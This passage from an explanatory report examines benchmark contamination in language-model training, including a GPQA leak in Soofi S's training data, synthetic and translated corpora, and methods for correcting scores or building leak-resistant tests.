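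The questions came from QA-base, a dataset of paraphrased questions from 25 benchmarks, in both languages. It was supposed to draw only on the benchmarks' training splits, the practice questions that many benchmark authors publish alongside the test, but four of its parts were contaminated with test items. GPQA has no separate practice questions, and the hosting site Hugging Face labels its only set "train", which may be how its test items got into QA-base.

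QA-base made up about 0.05% of the data mixture for the annealing phase, roughly the last quarter of training, when developers use their best data and gradually lower the learning rate. During training, the model's score on GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. That is 22 more correct answers, since the test has 198 questions according to *GPQA Diamond*, Liquid AI's description of how it runs the test.

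The leak may not account for all 22. The annealing phase also included a lot of material meant to improve reasoning, which would probably have helped a clean model too. The closest to a clean comparison is Nemotron 3 Nano, an NVIDIA model with the same architecture but different training data, which scored 33.8%. Soofi S scored 9.6 points higher, a lead of 19 questions. This is about two standard errors, so even this lead could partly be luck. Most likely, the paraphrases raised the score by several points, though the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

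Droste and colleagues now leave GPQA out of the model's average scores and have withdrawn a group of results on benchmarks they had described as held out. The correction is incomplete because the report still lists the model's GPQA lead over Nemotron 3 Nano as a strength of the training data and attributes it mainly to the annealing phase's focus on reasoning.

A leak like this matters most for models in the middle of the range. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a page of archived results, lists the best models at about 95% in September, so even a complete copy of the test could add only 5 points to their scores. Soofi S came second among five comparable models, only 2.5 points ahead of the third, so a leak that added a few points could explain its rank.

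In this case, a simple comparison before paraphrasing would have found all the questions, because they were still word-for-word copies of a public test. An n-gram search run after paraphrasing would have missed many of them.

### How much AI-written text carries test content

How much AI-written web pages contaminate a benchmark depends on how many of them restate test items, and how closely. An AI-written hotel review doesn't help a model answer graduate physics questions, and a person can leak a test item just as well as an AI system can. The share of new web pages that AI systems write is therefore weak evidence of contamination, however high it is.

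The nearest available measurement covers only close copies. Infini-gram mini, the search engine described earlier, has an online monitor, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, that checks new web crawls for test items. The table gives the percentage of items it marks as dirty in six crawls from the first half of 2025, in order. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and AGIEval is made up largely of questions from admission and licensing exams.

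| Benchmark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.5 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.1 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| AGIEval | 2.7 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 9.4 | 4.6 |

The rates go up and down without a steady rise. Half a year is a short time, and each crawl covers a different selection of pages, so a slow trend could easily be hidden. More importantly, the monitor does not detect paraphrases, so the drift in wording that Xu, Guan and colleagues expect could happen while the rates of exact matches stayed flat or even fell. The figures are therefore not evidence for or against their prediction.

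#### Synthetic text that developers make themselves

Developers produce much of the AI-written text in training data themselves rather than collecting it from the open web. In the first and longest phase of Soofi S's training, AI-rephrased web pages of medium-high quality made up about 9% of the mixture, and a collection of largely synthetic texts on science and reasoning made up another 6%. The full share is higher than 15% because there were other synthetic sources, including machine translations into German and AI-written commentary on computer code.

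NVIDIA generated even more text. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, it produced 2.83 trillion tokens in 22 Indian languages, mostly by translating English web pages. It used no more than 10 billion of them to train the larger model, and it plans to release the whole collection.

If one of the English pages quotes a test question with its answer, translation on this scale could add copies of that question to the collection in many languages and, for some of them, in two scripts. NVIDIA instructed the translating model to preserve facts and mathematical expressions, which would keep the answer intact. An English n-gram search would find none of the translated copies.

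NVIDIA recorded the source of each translation, which is one advantage of its process over the open web. A developer who finds a test item in an English page can therefore delete every translation of that page without having to recognise the item in Telugu or Santali. The same would work for rephrased web pages if whoever made them kept similar records and passed them on.

The second reason given by Xu, Guan and colleagues applies more to AI-written text found on the web than to text developers generate themselves. Nobody can trace a paraphrase on an anonymous web page back to its source, so a filter has to recognise it by its meaning. Text that developers generate is often closer to the benchmarks, because they want practice material for the same skills, but they can check the source material before rewording it. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that Olmo 3's pre-training data contains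 relatively few deliberate rephrasings. They expect semantic duplicates to be more common in the unpublished corpora of leading developers, which is plausible, but nobody outside those companies can count them.

### Where ordinary learning ends

Many researchers would object that most of these duplicates are simply good training material. Pupils prepare for an arithmetic exam by doing arithmetic, and few people would call it cheating if an exam question resembled one from the textbook. A model that can solve new short programming exercises because it has solved many others has learned to program, at least at that level.

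This objection is hard to dismiss because of how a semantic duplicate is defined. A textbook exercise that gives the tank problem new numbers has a different answer, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the original, so it counts as a semantic duplicate. So does every other exercise of the same kind. The finding that all MBPP problems have duplicates therefore mostly reflects the fact that MBPP consists of stock exercises that any programming course would include.

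Dekoninck and colleagues avoid the difficulty by ignoring what the training data contains. They define contamination as performance that is "artificially inflated and non-generalizing", so if training on copies of test items also raises a model's scores on new tests of the same skill, the gain isn't contamination. By this definition, the MBPP duplicates in the fine-tuning experiment were mostly legitimate, since the model also improved on HumanEval, but the MuSR duplicates are suspect.

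Spiesberger and colleagues raise a broader version of the objection against their own work, which is that developers may no longer need models that cope with unfamiliar problems, as long as training covers every task that people commonly want done. They accept that this is a reasonable goal, but reply that it changes what a benchmark score means. Researchers usually read a score as an estimate of how well a model will do on problems it has not practised, which requires the test to be separate from the training data. If the training data covers the test, the score estimates performance on practised problems, which may differ from how the model performs when a user brings a new one.

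Their reply is sound, and how much it matters depends on what the score is for. MuSR is meant to measure reasoning over long texts. After a model has trained on hundreds of murder mysteries from the same generator, a score of 87% accurately measures how well it solves such mysteries. That would be enough for someone who wanted a model to solve murder mysteries, but the score is a poor guide to how the model would handle a legal file or a medical history.

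Unequal practice also distorts comparisons between models. Even without the GPQA error, QA-base would have given Soofi S paraphrased practice questions for up to 25 benchmarks. Droste and colleagues note that other developers do something similar, and using a training split is within the rules. But a model that has had this practice will look stronger next to one that hasn't, by an amount that may not carry over to other tasks. Soofi S scored 1.6 points higher than Nemotron 3 Nano on HumanEval and 2.7 points higher on MBPP, both older programming benchmarks, but 7.1 points lower on LBPP, a newer one designed with contamination in mind. Narrow practice would produce this pattern, but so would other differences in the training data, and LBPP is a small test.

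A search of the corpus cannot show whether a model has learned a general method or only a format, because two models may learn different things from the same exercise. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting each main benchmark alongside a control benchmark from the same field on which the model scores well above chance. Of the three controls in their own study, only HumanEval met both conditions, and it was the only one on which the score rose.

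## Correcting scores after training and building tests that withstand exposure

A developer that finds test items in a finished model's training data could remove them and train the model again, but doing so costs millions of dollars for a large model. Further training on fresh text can make a model forget the items, though some of the score gain from contamination may return after post-training. Anyone else who wants a fair score has to correct the model's score or use a different test.

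The simplest correction is to drop the items that a detector flags. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, work out what the score on the remaining items would be:

score = [(1 − e)(1 − f) × a + e × m × b] ÷ [(1 − e)(1 − f) + e × m]

Here *e* is the share of items exposed, *f* is the share of unexposed items that the detector wrongly flags, and *m* is the share of exposed items that it misses. The model's accuracy is *a* on unexposed items and *b* on exposed ones.

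Suppose a model scores 50% on unexposed items (*a*) and 90% on exposed ones (*b*). In one of their tests, Min-K% Prob missed about 14% of the exposed items and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. At those rates, with 30% of items exposed, filtering lowers the score from 62% to 52.5%, close to the model's 50% on unexposed items. With 80% exposed, it lowers the score from 82% to only 65%. By Chai and colleagues' own formula, then, filtering works fairly well when contamination is moderate and the detector is good, although they conclude that it is inadequate. The bigger problem is that Min-K% Prob did little better than guessing on ordinary pre-training data, and filtering by guesswork would leave the score in the 30% case at 62%.

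### Changing how the model answers

Chai and colleagues propose DeconIEP, a method that keeps every item and changes how the model processes it. DeconIEP slightly alters the item's token embeddings (the lists of numbers that the model works with) to try to disrupt the model's memory of the item without changing the item's meaning.

1. The evaluator picks a reference model with less exposure, usually the version of the same model from before fine-tuning.
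2. A small network, the generator, proposes a change to the embeddings of each question. No number may move by more than 0.001.
3. The evaluator trains the generator on 400 benchmark questions, until the suspect model gives roughly the same probabilities as the reference model.
4. The suspect model takes the test with the generator switched on. Its own parameters and the wording of the questions stay the same.

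To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned three models on general instructions mixed with questions from MMLU or TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. They also trained clean versions on the same number of examples without any benchmark questions. The table shows accuracy on the leaked questions after the models had seen each one three times.

| Benchmark | Model | Clean | Contaminated | Corrected |
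|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Mistral | 45.1% | 89.2% | 45.8% |
| | Qwen2.5 | 67.0% | 90.5% | 78.5% |
| | Llama 3 | 57.6% | 92.1% | 74.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Mistral | 28.7% | 97.6% | 53.3% |
| | Qwen2.5 | 55.5% | 97.6% | 62.0% |
| | Llama 3 | 47.4% | 98.6% | 53.6% |

The corrected scores were between 1 and 25 points too high. When the models had seen each question only once, the error was 3 to 8 points. The correction also lowered accuracy by 1 to 4 points on whichever of the two benchmarks had not leaked. Chai and colleagues measured this drop on the contaminated models, so it is only indirect evidence of how the correction would affect a clean model wrongly suspected of contamination.

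The result depends heavily on how far the embeddings are allowed to move. For Llama 3 on MMLU, tripling the limit cut the error from 16.5 points to 3.4, but the loss on the other benchmark rose from 4.1 points to 7.0. The researchers could measure the error because they had a clean model to compare with. Without one, an evaluator cannot tell which limit gives the right score.

A correction can also lower a score too much. Another method the researchers tested samples many answers and adjusts for suspiciously repetitive ones. It left Mistral with 22.4% on the leaked MMLU questions, below both the clean model's 45.1% and the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

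DeconIEP also makes the suspect model imitate the reference model, so it could remove real knowledge of the subject that the suspect model gained from fine-tuning. In the TruthfulQA experiment, the contaminated models answered 86% to 93% of the *unleaked* questions correctly, compared with 27% to 57% for the clean models. The contaminated models had evidently learned something that the benchmark's correct answers have in common, and the correction removed much of their gain on the unleaked questions.

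### Unlearning

Unlearning changes the model itself by training it further to remove the effect of particular data. In *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination*, Sun, Zhan and Gales (2026) developed a version that needs neither a clean model nor a list of the exposed items. They reasoned that a memorised answer depends on when the item appeared in training, while an answer the model can work out does not. Copies of a model trained on the same data in different orders should therefore disagree more about memorised items.

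1. Train five copies of the model, changing the order of the data.
2. For each multiple-choice item, record the probability that each copy gives the correct option, and calculate the standard deviation, σ.
3. Multiply the probability of the correct option by 1 − 2σ, and share what is left among the other options in proportion to their existing probabilities.
4. Fine-tune the model to produce these adjusted probabilities.

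Suppose three copies give the correct option a probability of 0.9 and two give it 0.4. The standard deviation is about 0.24, so the method cuts a probability of 0.9 to about 0.46. If all five copies had given 0.9, the probability would have stayed at 0.9.

The researchers used two models with 3 billion parameters and two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and a multiple-choice version of MATH. They trained the contaminated models on half of a benchmark and the comparison models on the other half, so both were trained on the format. In the table, "Clean" is the comparison model's accuracy on the half that only the contaminated model was trained on.

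| Benchmark | Model | Clean | Contaminated | After unlearning | Accuracy on unexposed half, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.2 | 43.4% | 60.6% | 52.0% | 42.2% → 33.1% |
| | Qwen2.5 | 44.8% | 69.4% | 57.2% | 46.0% → 38.4% |
| MATH | Llama 3.2 | 55.3% | 77.4% | 65.3% | 54.6% → 48.5% |
| | Qwen2.5 | 65.8% | 85.6% | 73.0% | 65.4% → 58.5% |

Unlearning removed only about half of the inflation, and it lowered scores by 6 to 9 points on the half of the items that the model had never seen. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's abstract that the method preserves performance on uncontaminated data. Sun, Zhan and Gales did not report applying the method to a fully clean model, but the losses on unseen items suggest that it would unfairly lower such a model's score.

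The two errors nearly cancel over the whole benchmark. Llama 3.2 scores 42.6% on all of MMLU-Pro after unlearning, and without exposure it would have scored about 42.8%. The errors cancel only because half the items were exposed. If only a tenth had been exposed, and unlearning had changed the accuracy on each group by the same amount, the corrected score would have been about 35% instead of 42%.

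Sun, Zhan and Gales also ran DeconIEP on their models. It brought accuracy on the exposed items to within 1 to 5 points of the clean score, but lowered accuracy on the unexposed half by 10 to 11 points. Chai and colleagues had found a loss of at most about 4 points, but on an unrelated benchmark. The larger loss is more relevant to an evaluator, who will apply the correction without knowing which items leaked.

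Both methods also require things that outsiders rarely have. DeconIEP needs access to the model's internal numbers and a cleaner version of the same model, and unlearning needs several trained copies. The developer could supply these, but it would be simpler for the developer to search its own training data for the test items and score the unexposed ones separately.

### Rewriting the questions

An evaluator can also rewrite the benchmark instead of changing the model. Rewording the questions alone is unlikely to be enough. In the DeconIEP experiment, the contaminated Llama 3 model correctly answered 92.1% of the leaked MMLU questions and 90.1% of their paraphrases.

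In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 20 ways of rewriting a benchmark on ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. They used ARC-Challenge, MMLU, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and RepliQA, a set of questions about invented people and places. They started with 14 models and dropped four that failed at least one of three contamination tests, including Min-K% Prob and the ordering test. Those tests miss a lot of contamination, so some of the ten remaining models may have already seen some of the items. The exception is RepliQA, which was too new for any of the models to have trained on it.

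The researchers contaminated each model in two ways. For mild contamination, they mixed three copies of the benchmark with 20,000 ordinary instruction examples and trained on the mixture once. For intensive contamination, they trained on the benchmark alone three times. The model saw each item three times in both cases, so the methods differed mainly in whether the items were mixed with other data. Mild contamination raised MMLU scores by 2 to 16 points, and intensive contamination raised them by 4 to 19.

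They judged each rewriting method by two measures:

- **Fidelity** is the share of items on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, in the original and rewritten versions.
- **Resistance** is the share of rewritten items on which the clean and contaminated models get the same result.

Items need to be compared one by one because a model can get the same score on two versions of a test by answering different questions correctly. If it gets only questions 1 to 5 right on a ten-question test and only questions 6 to 10 right on the rewritten version, it scores 50% both times, but the fidelity is zero. A useful method has to do well on both fidelity and resistance, because leaving a benchmark unchanged gives perfect fidelity and replacing it with an unrelated one could give high resistance. The table shows average results on MMLU.

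| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.927 | 0.883 | 0.854 |
| Options in a new order | 0.814 | 0.891 | 0.868 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| Added context, new wording, extra wrong option and new order | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
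| New question in a similar style | 0.696 | 0.912 | 0.893 |
| New question testing recall of related facts | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |
| New question asking for analysis | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

Sixteen of the methods were meant to preserve each question's meaning. None significantly improved resistance over the unchanged version on every benchmark where it could be used. The other four had GPT-4o write new questions based on the old ones. These methods significantly improved resistance on both benchmarks tested, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but had much lower fidelity. Sun, Wang and colleagues conclude that no method does well on both resistance and fidelity.

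Translation on RepliQA looks like an exception. Translating the questions into Chinese raised resistance from 0.709 to 0.966 under mild contamination, with a fidelity of 0.962. The fidelity score is less informative than the resistance score, because a clean model cannot know facts about invented people. It got nearly every question wrong in both languages, which counts as high fidelity. The resistance score suggests that models which had memorised arbitrary facts in English could rarely recall them in Chinese. Translation did not help in this way on GSM8K, where a model can work out the answer.

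Both measures have weaknesses. Resistance falls whenever training changes an answer, even if the change isn't due to memorization. On the unchanged GSM8K, mild contamination altered about 25% of the results but raised the average score by only 11.5 points, so about 7% of the answers must have gone from right to wrong. High resistance can mean that the new questions are too easy to distinguish the models. If a clean model got two-thirds of the original questions and all of the new ones right, fidelity would be 0.67, close to the figures in the table.

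Low fidelity means that the new questions measure something different and need checking, but not necessarily that they are bad. Some had faulty answer keys, though. The rewriting turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States without updating the key, and the key to one of the newly written questions was also wrong. Checking every question by hand would use up much of the saving from automatic rewriting.

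The unlearning study supports comparing individual items. Rewording the questions and shuffling the options lowered Llama 3.2's score on the exposed half of MMLU-Pro from 60.6% to 51.8%, about as much as unlearning did, and barely affected the unexposed half. But the model's answer probabilities on individual items moved further from those of the clean model. An evaluator who wants only an overall score might still prefer this method, which takes less work than unlearning, provided the item-level errors also cancel out for other models.

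### Benchmarks that models cannot learn from

A more radical proposal is to publish benchmarks in a form that a model can answer but not learn from. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* defines this formally. Let *D* be the original text, φ a transformation of it and M a model. The published version, φ(D), is contamination-resistant if M(φ(D)) gives valid results on the task, but training M on φ(D) does not improve its "generalized performance".

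The definition has a gap. A model that memorises test items improves on those items without improving in general, so a dataset that a model could memorise perfectly would still satisfy the condition. The rest of the paper makes clear that the aim is stricter, namely data that standard training methods cannot learn from at all. It also sets three requirements:

- It should be impractical to recover the original questions (irreversibility).
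- A model should give about the same output as it would for the original text (equivalence).
- Evaluators should be able to convert the data for use with other models (interoperability).

The proposed construction relies on how Transformers, the design behind most current language models, store the text they have processed. Each layer calculates two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which the model uses to process later tokens. To continue a text, the model needs only the stored keys and values and one further list for the last token, whereas normal training needs the tokens themselves.

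1. The benchmark's authors feed each question into a widely used "anchor" model.
2. They publish the stored numbers and the answer in plain text, but not the question.
3. An evaluator converts the numbers into the format of the model under test, using a mapping calculated from the two models' parameters.
4. The model continues from the converted numbers, and the evaluator marks its output in the usual way.

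A crawler that copied such a file would collect an answer with no readable question, so the scheme should prevent most accidental exposure. It would be much weaker against deliberate cheating. If a model can answer from the stored numbers, a user could probably recover the question by adding an instruction to repeat it. A developer could also hold the stored numbers fixed and train the model to produce the published answers from them.

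The paper acknowledges that attackers have recovered text from stored keys and values, though mainly in models with an older type of attention, the mechanism that combines information across tokens. To prevent this, it suggests adding noise to the keys and values or scrambling them. But stronger protection is likely to make the data less equivalent to the original. Outsiders also could no longer read the questions to check for mistakes, which would be a serious loss given how many faulty tests OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

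Conversion between models is the least certain step. The paper relies on earlier successes with related problems, such as joining the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another, but does not demonstrate a converted benchmark. If conversion works better for models that resemble the anchor, those models would have an unfair advantage. The scheme also excludes non-Transformer models and is poorly suited to long conversations and agent tasks, where each step depends on the one before.

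Storage is another problem. For one older Llama model, the numbers take up 50 GB per 100,000 tokens, so a 30-token question, about the length of the tank problem, would need 15 MB. The paper proposes keeping as little as 0.7% of this. For a 30-token question, that is less than one token's data, so this much compression can hardly work for short questions.

### Refreshed and private tests

A refreshed benchmark replaces its questions regularly. AntiLeakBench, for example, automatically builds questions from facts that have changed since a model's training cutoff. Refreshing is the most direct protection against exposure in training, but it lasts only until the next generation of models trains on the published questions. If people write the questions, the cost also recurs with every new set. According to Sun, Wang and colleagues, the 448 questions in GPQA cost more than $120,000.

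*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* argues that changing the questions makes it hard to track progress over time. Evaluators can reduce this problem by running older models on each new set, as ConStat does with its reference models, but only while the older models remain available. A refreshed test is therefore better for comparing current models than for measuring progress over many years.

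A private benchmark can use the same questions for longer, but someone has to be trusted with them. If the developer shares the model's parameters, the evaluator can run the test without revealing the questions. Commercial developers rarely agree to this, so the evaluator usually sends the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. A system called TRUCE uses a secure computing environment to hide the model from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. Outsiders still cannot check the questions, and small developers may struggle to pay for access.

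Even a private test set that never leaks closes only one of the five routes that Angulo and colleagues describe. Regularly replacing its questions as well would close more of them, but the test would then have the drawbacks of both approaches.

### Whether private benchmarks last longer

If exposure were the main reason that scores on public benchmarks rise, private benchmarks should remain useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, looked for this difference in 60 benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models score too close together to be told apart. Their index compares the highest score, *s₁*, with the fifth highest, *s₅*:

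R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] ÷ √n}

saturation = exp(−R²)

Here *n* is the number of test items. An index near 1 means that the top five models are practically tied, and Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high. By this standard, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated. The researchers found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks and rejected the hypothesis that public ones saturate faster.

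That conclusion is too strong, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if only 20% of all private benchmarks were saturated, compared with almost half of the whole sample, a random set of four would include two or more saturated ones about 18% of the time. The study also recorded scores at only one point in time, so it did not measure how quickly any benchmark became saturated.

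The index depends on a debatable choice. A standard error normally uses *n*, but the researchers used its square root to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results. For a benchmark with 1,000 items and top scores of 92% and 88%, this gives a high index of 0.75, while the full *n* would give almost zero. When the researchers switched to the full *n*, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order remained similar.

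If private benchmarks saturate as often as public ones, real progress could explain it. Models that become good enough at a task will all score near the top of any test of it, whether or not they have seen the questions. The greater exposure of public benchmarks would then make little difference to when they saturate.

Leakage by other routes would produce the same pattern. A private benchmark's source documents may be online, its questions may have reached developers through earlier tests, and developers may train on large numbers of similar problems. Akhtar and colleagues favour a related explanation, in which developers gradually adapt their models to a fixed format even if no question leaks. They found that 54.5% of benchmarks over five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two, but the trend was not statistically significant. Older benchmarks have also had more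 time to leak, and developers have had more time to build better models.

Saturation is a poor test of contamination because it measures the gaps between models' scores, not how high the scores are. If exposure raised each of the top five scores by 5 points, the gaps between them would stay the same. If it raised only the best score, its lead would grow and the benchmark would look less saturated.

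Benchmark developers could get clearer evidence by splitting their questions at random and publishing only half. The two halves would be about equally hard, so if a model did much better on the published half, exposure would probably be the reason. The comparison could not separate real progress from the effects of leaked source documents or practice on similar problems, because all three would raise both scores.
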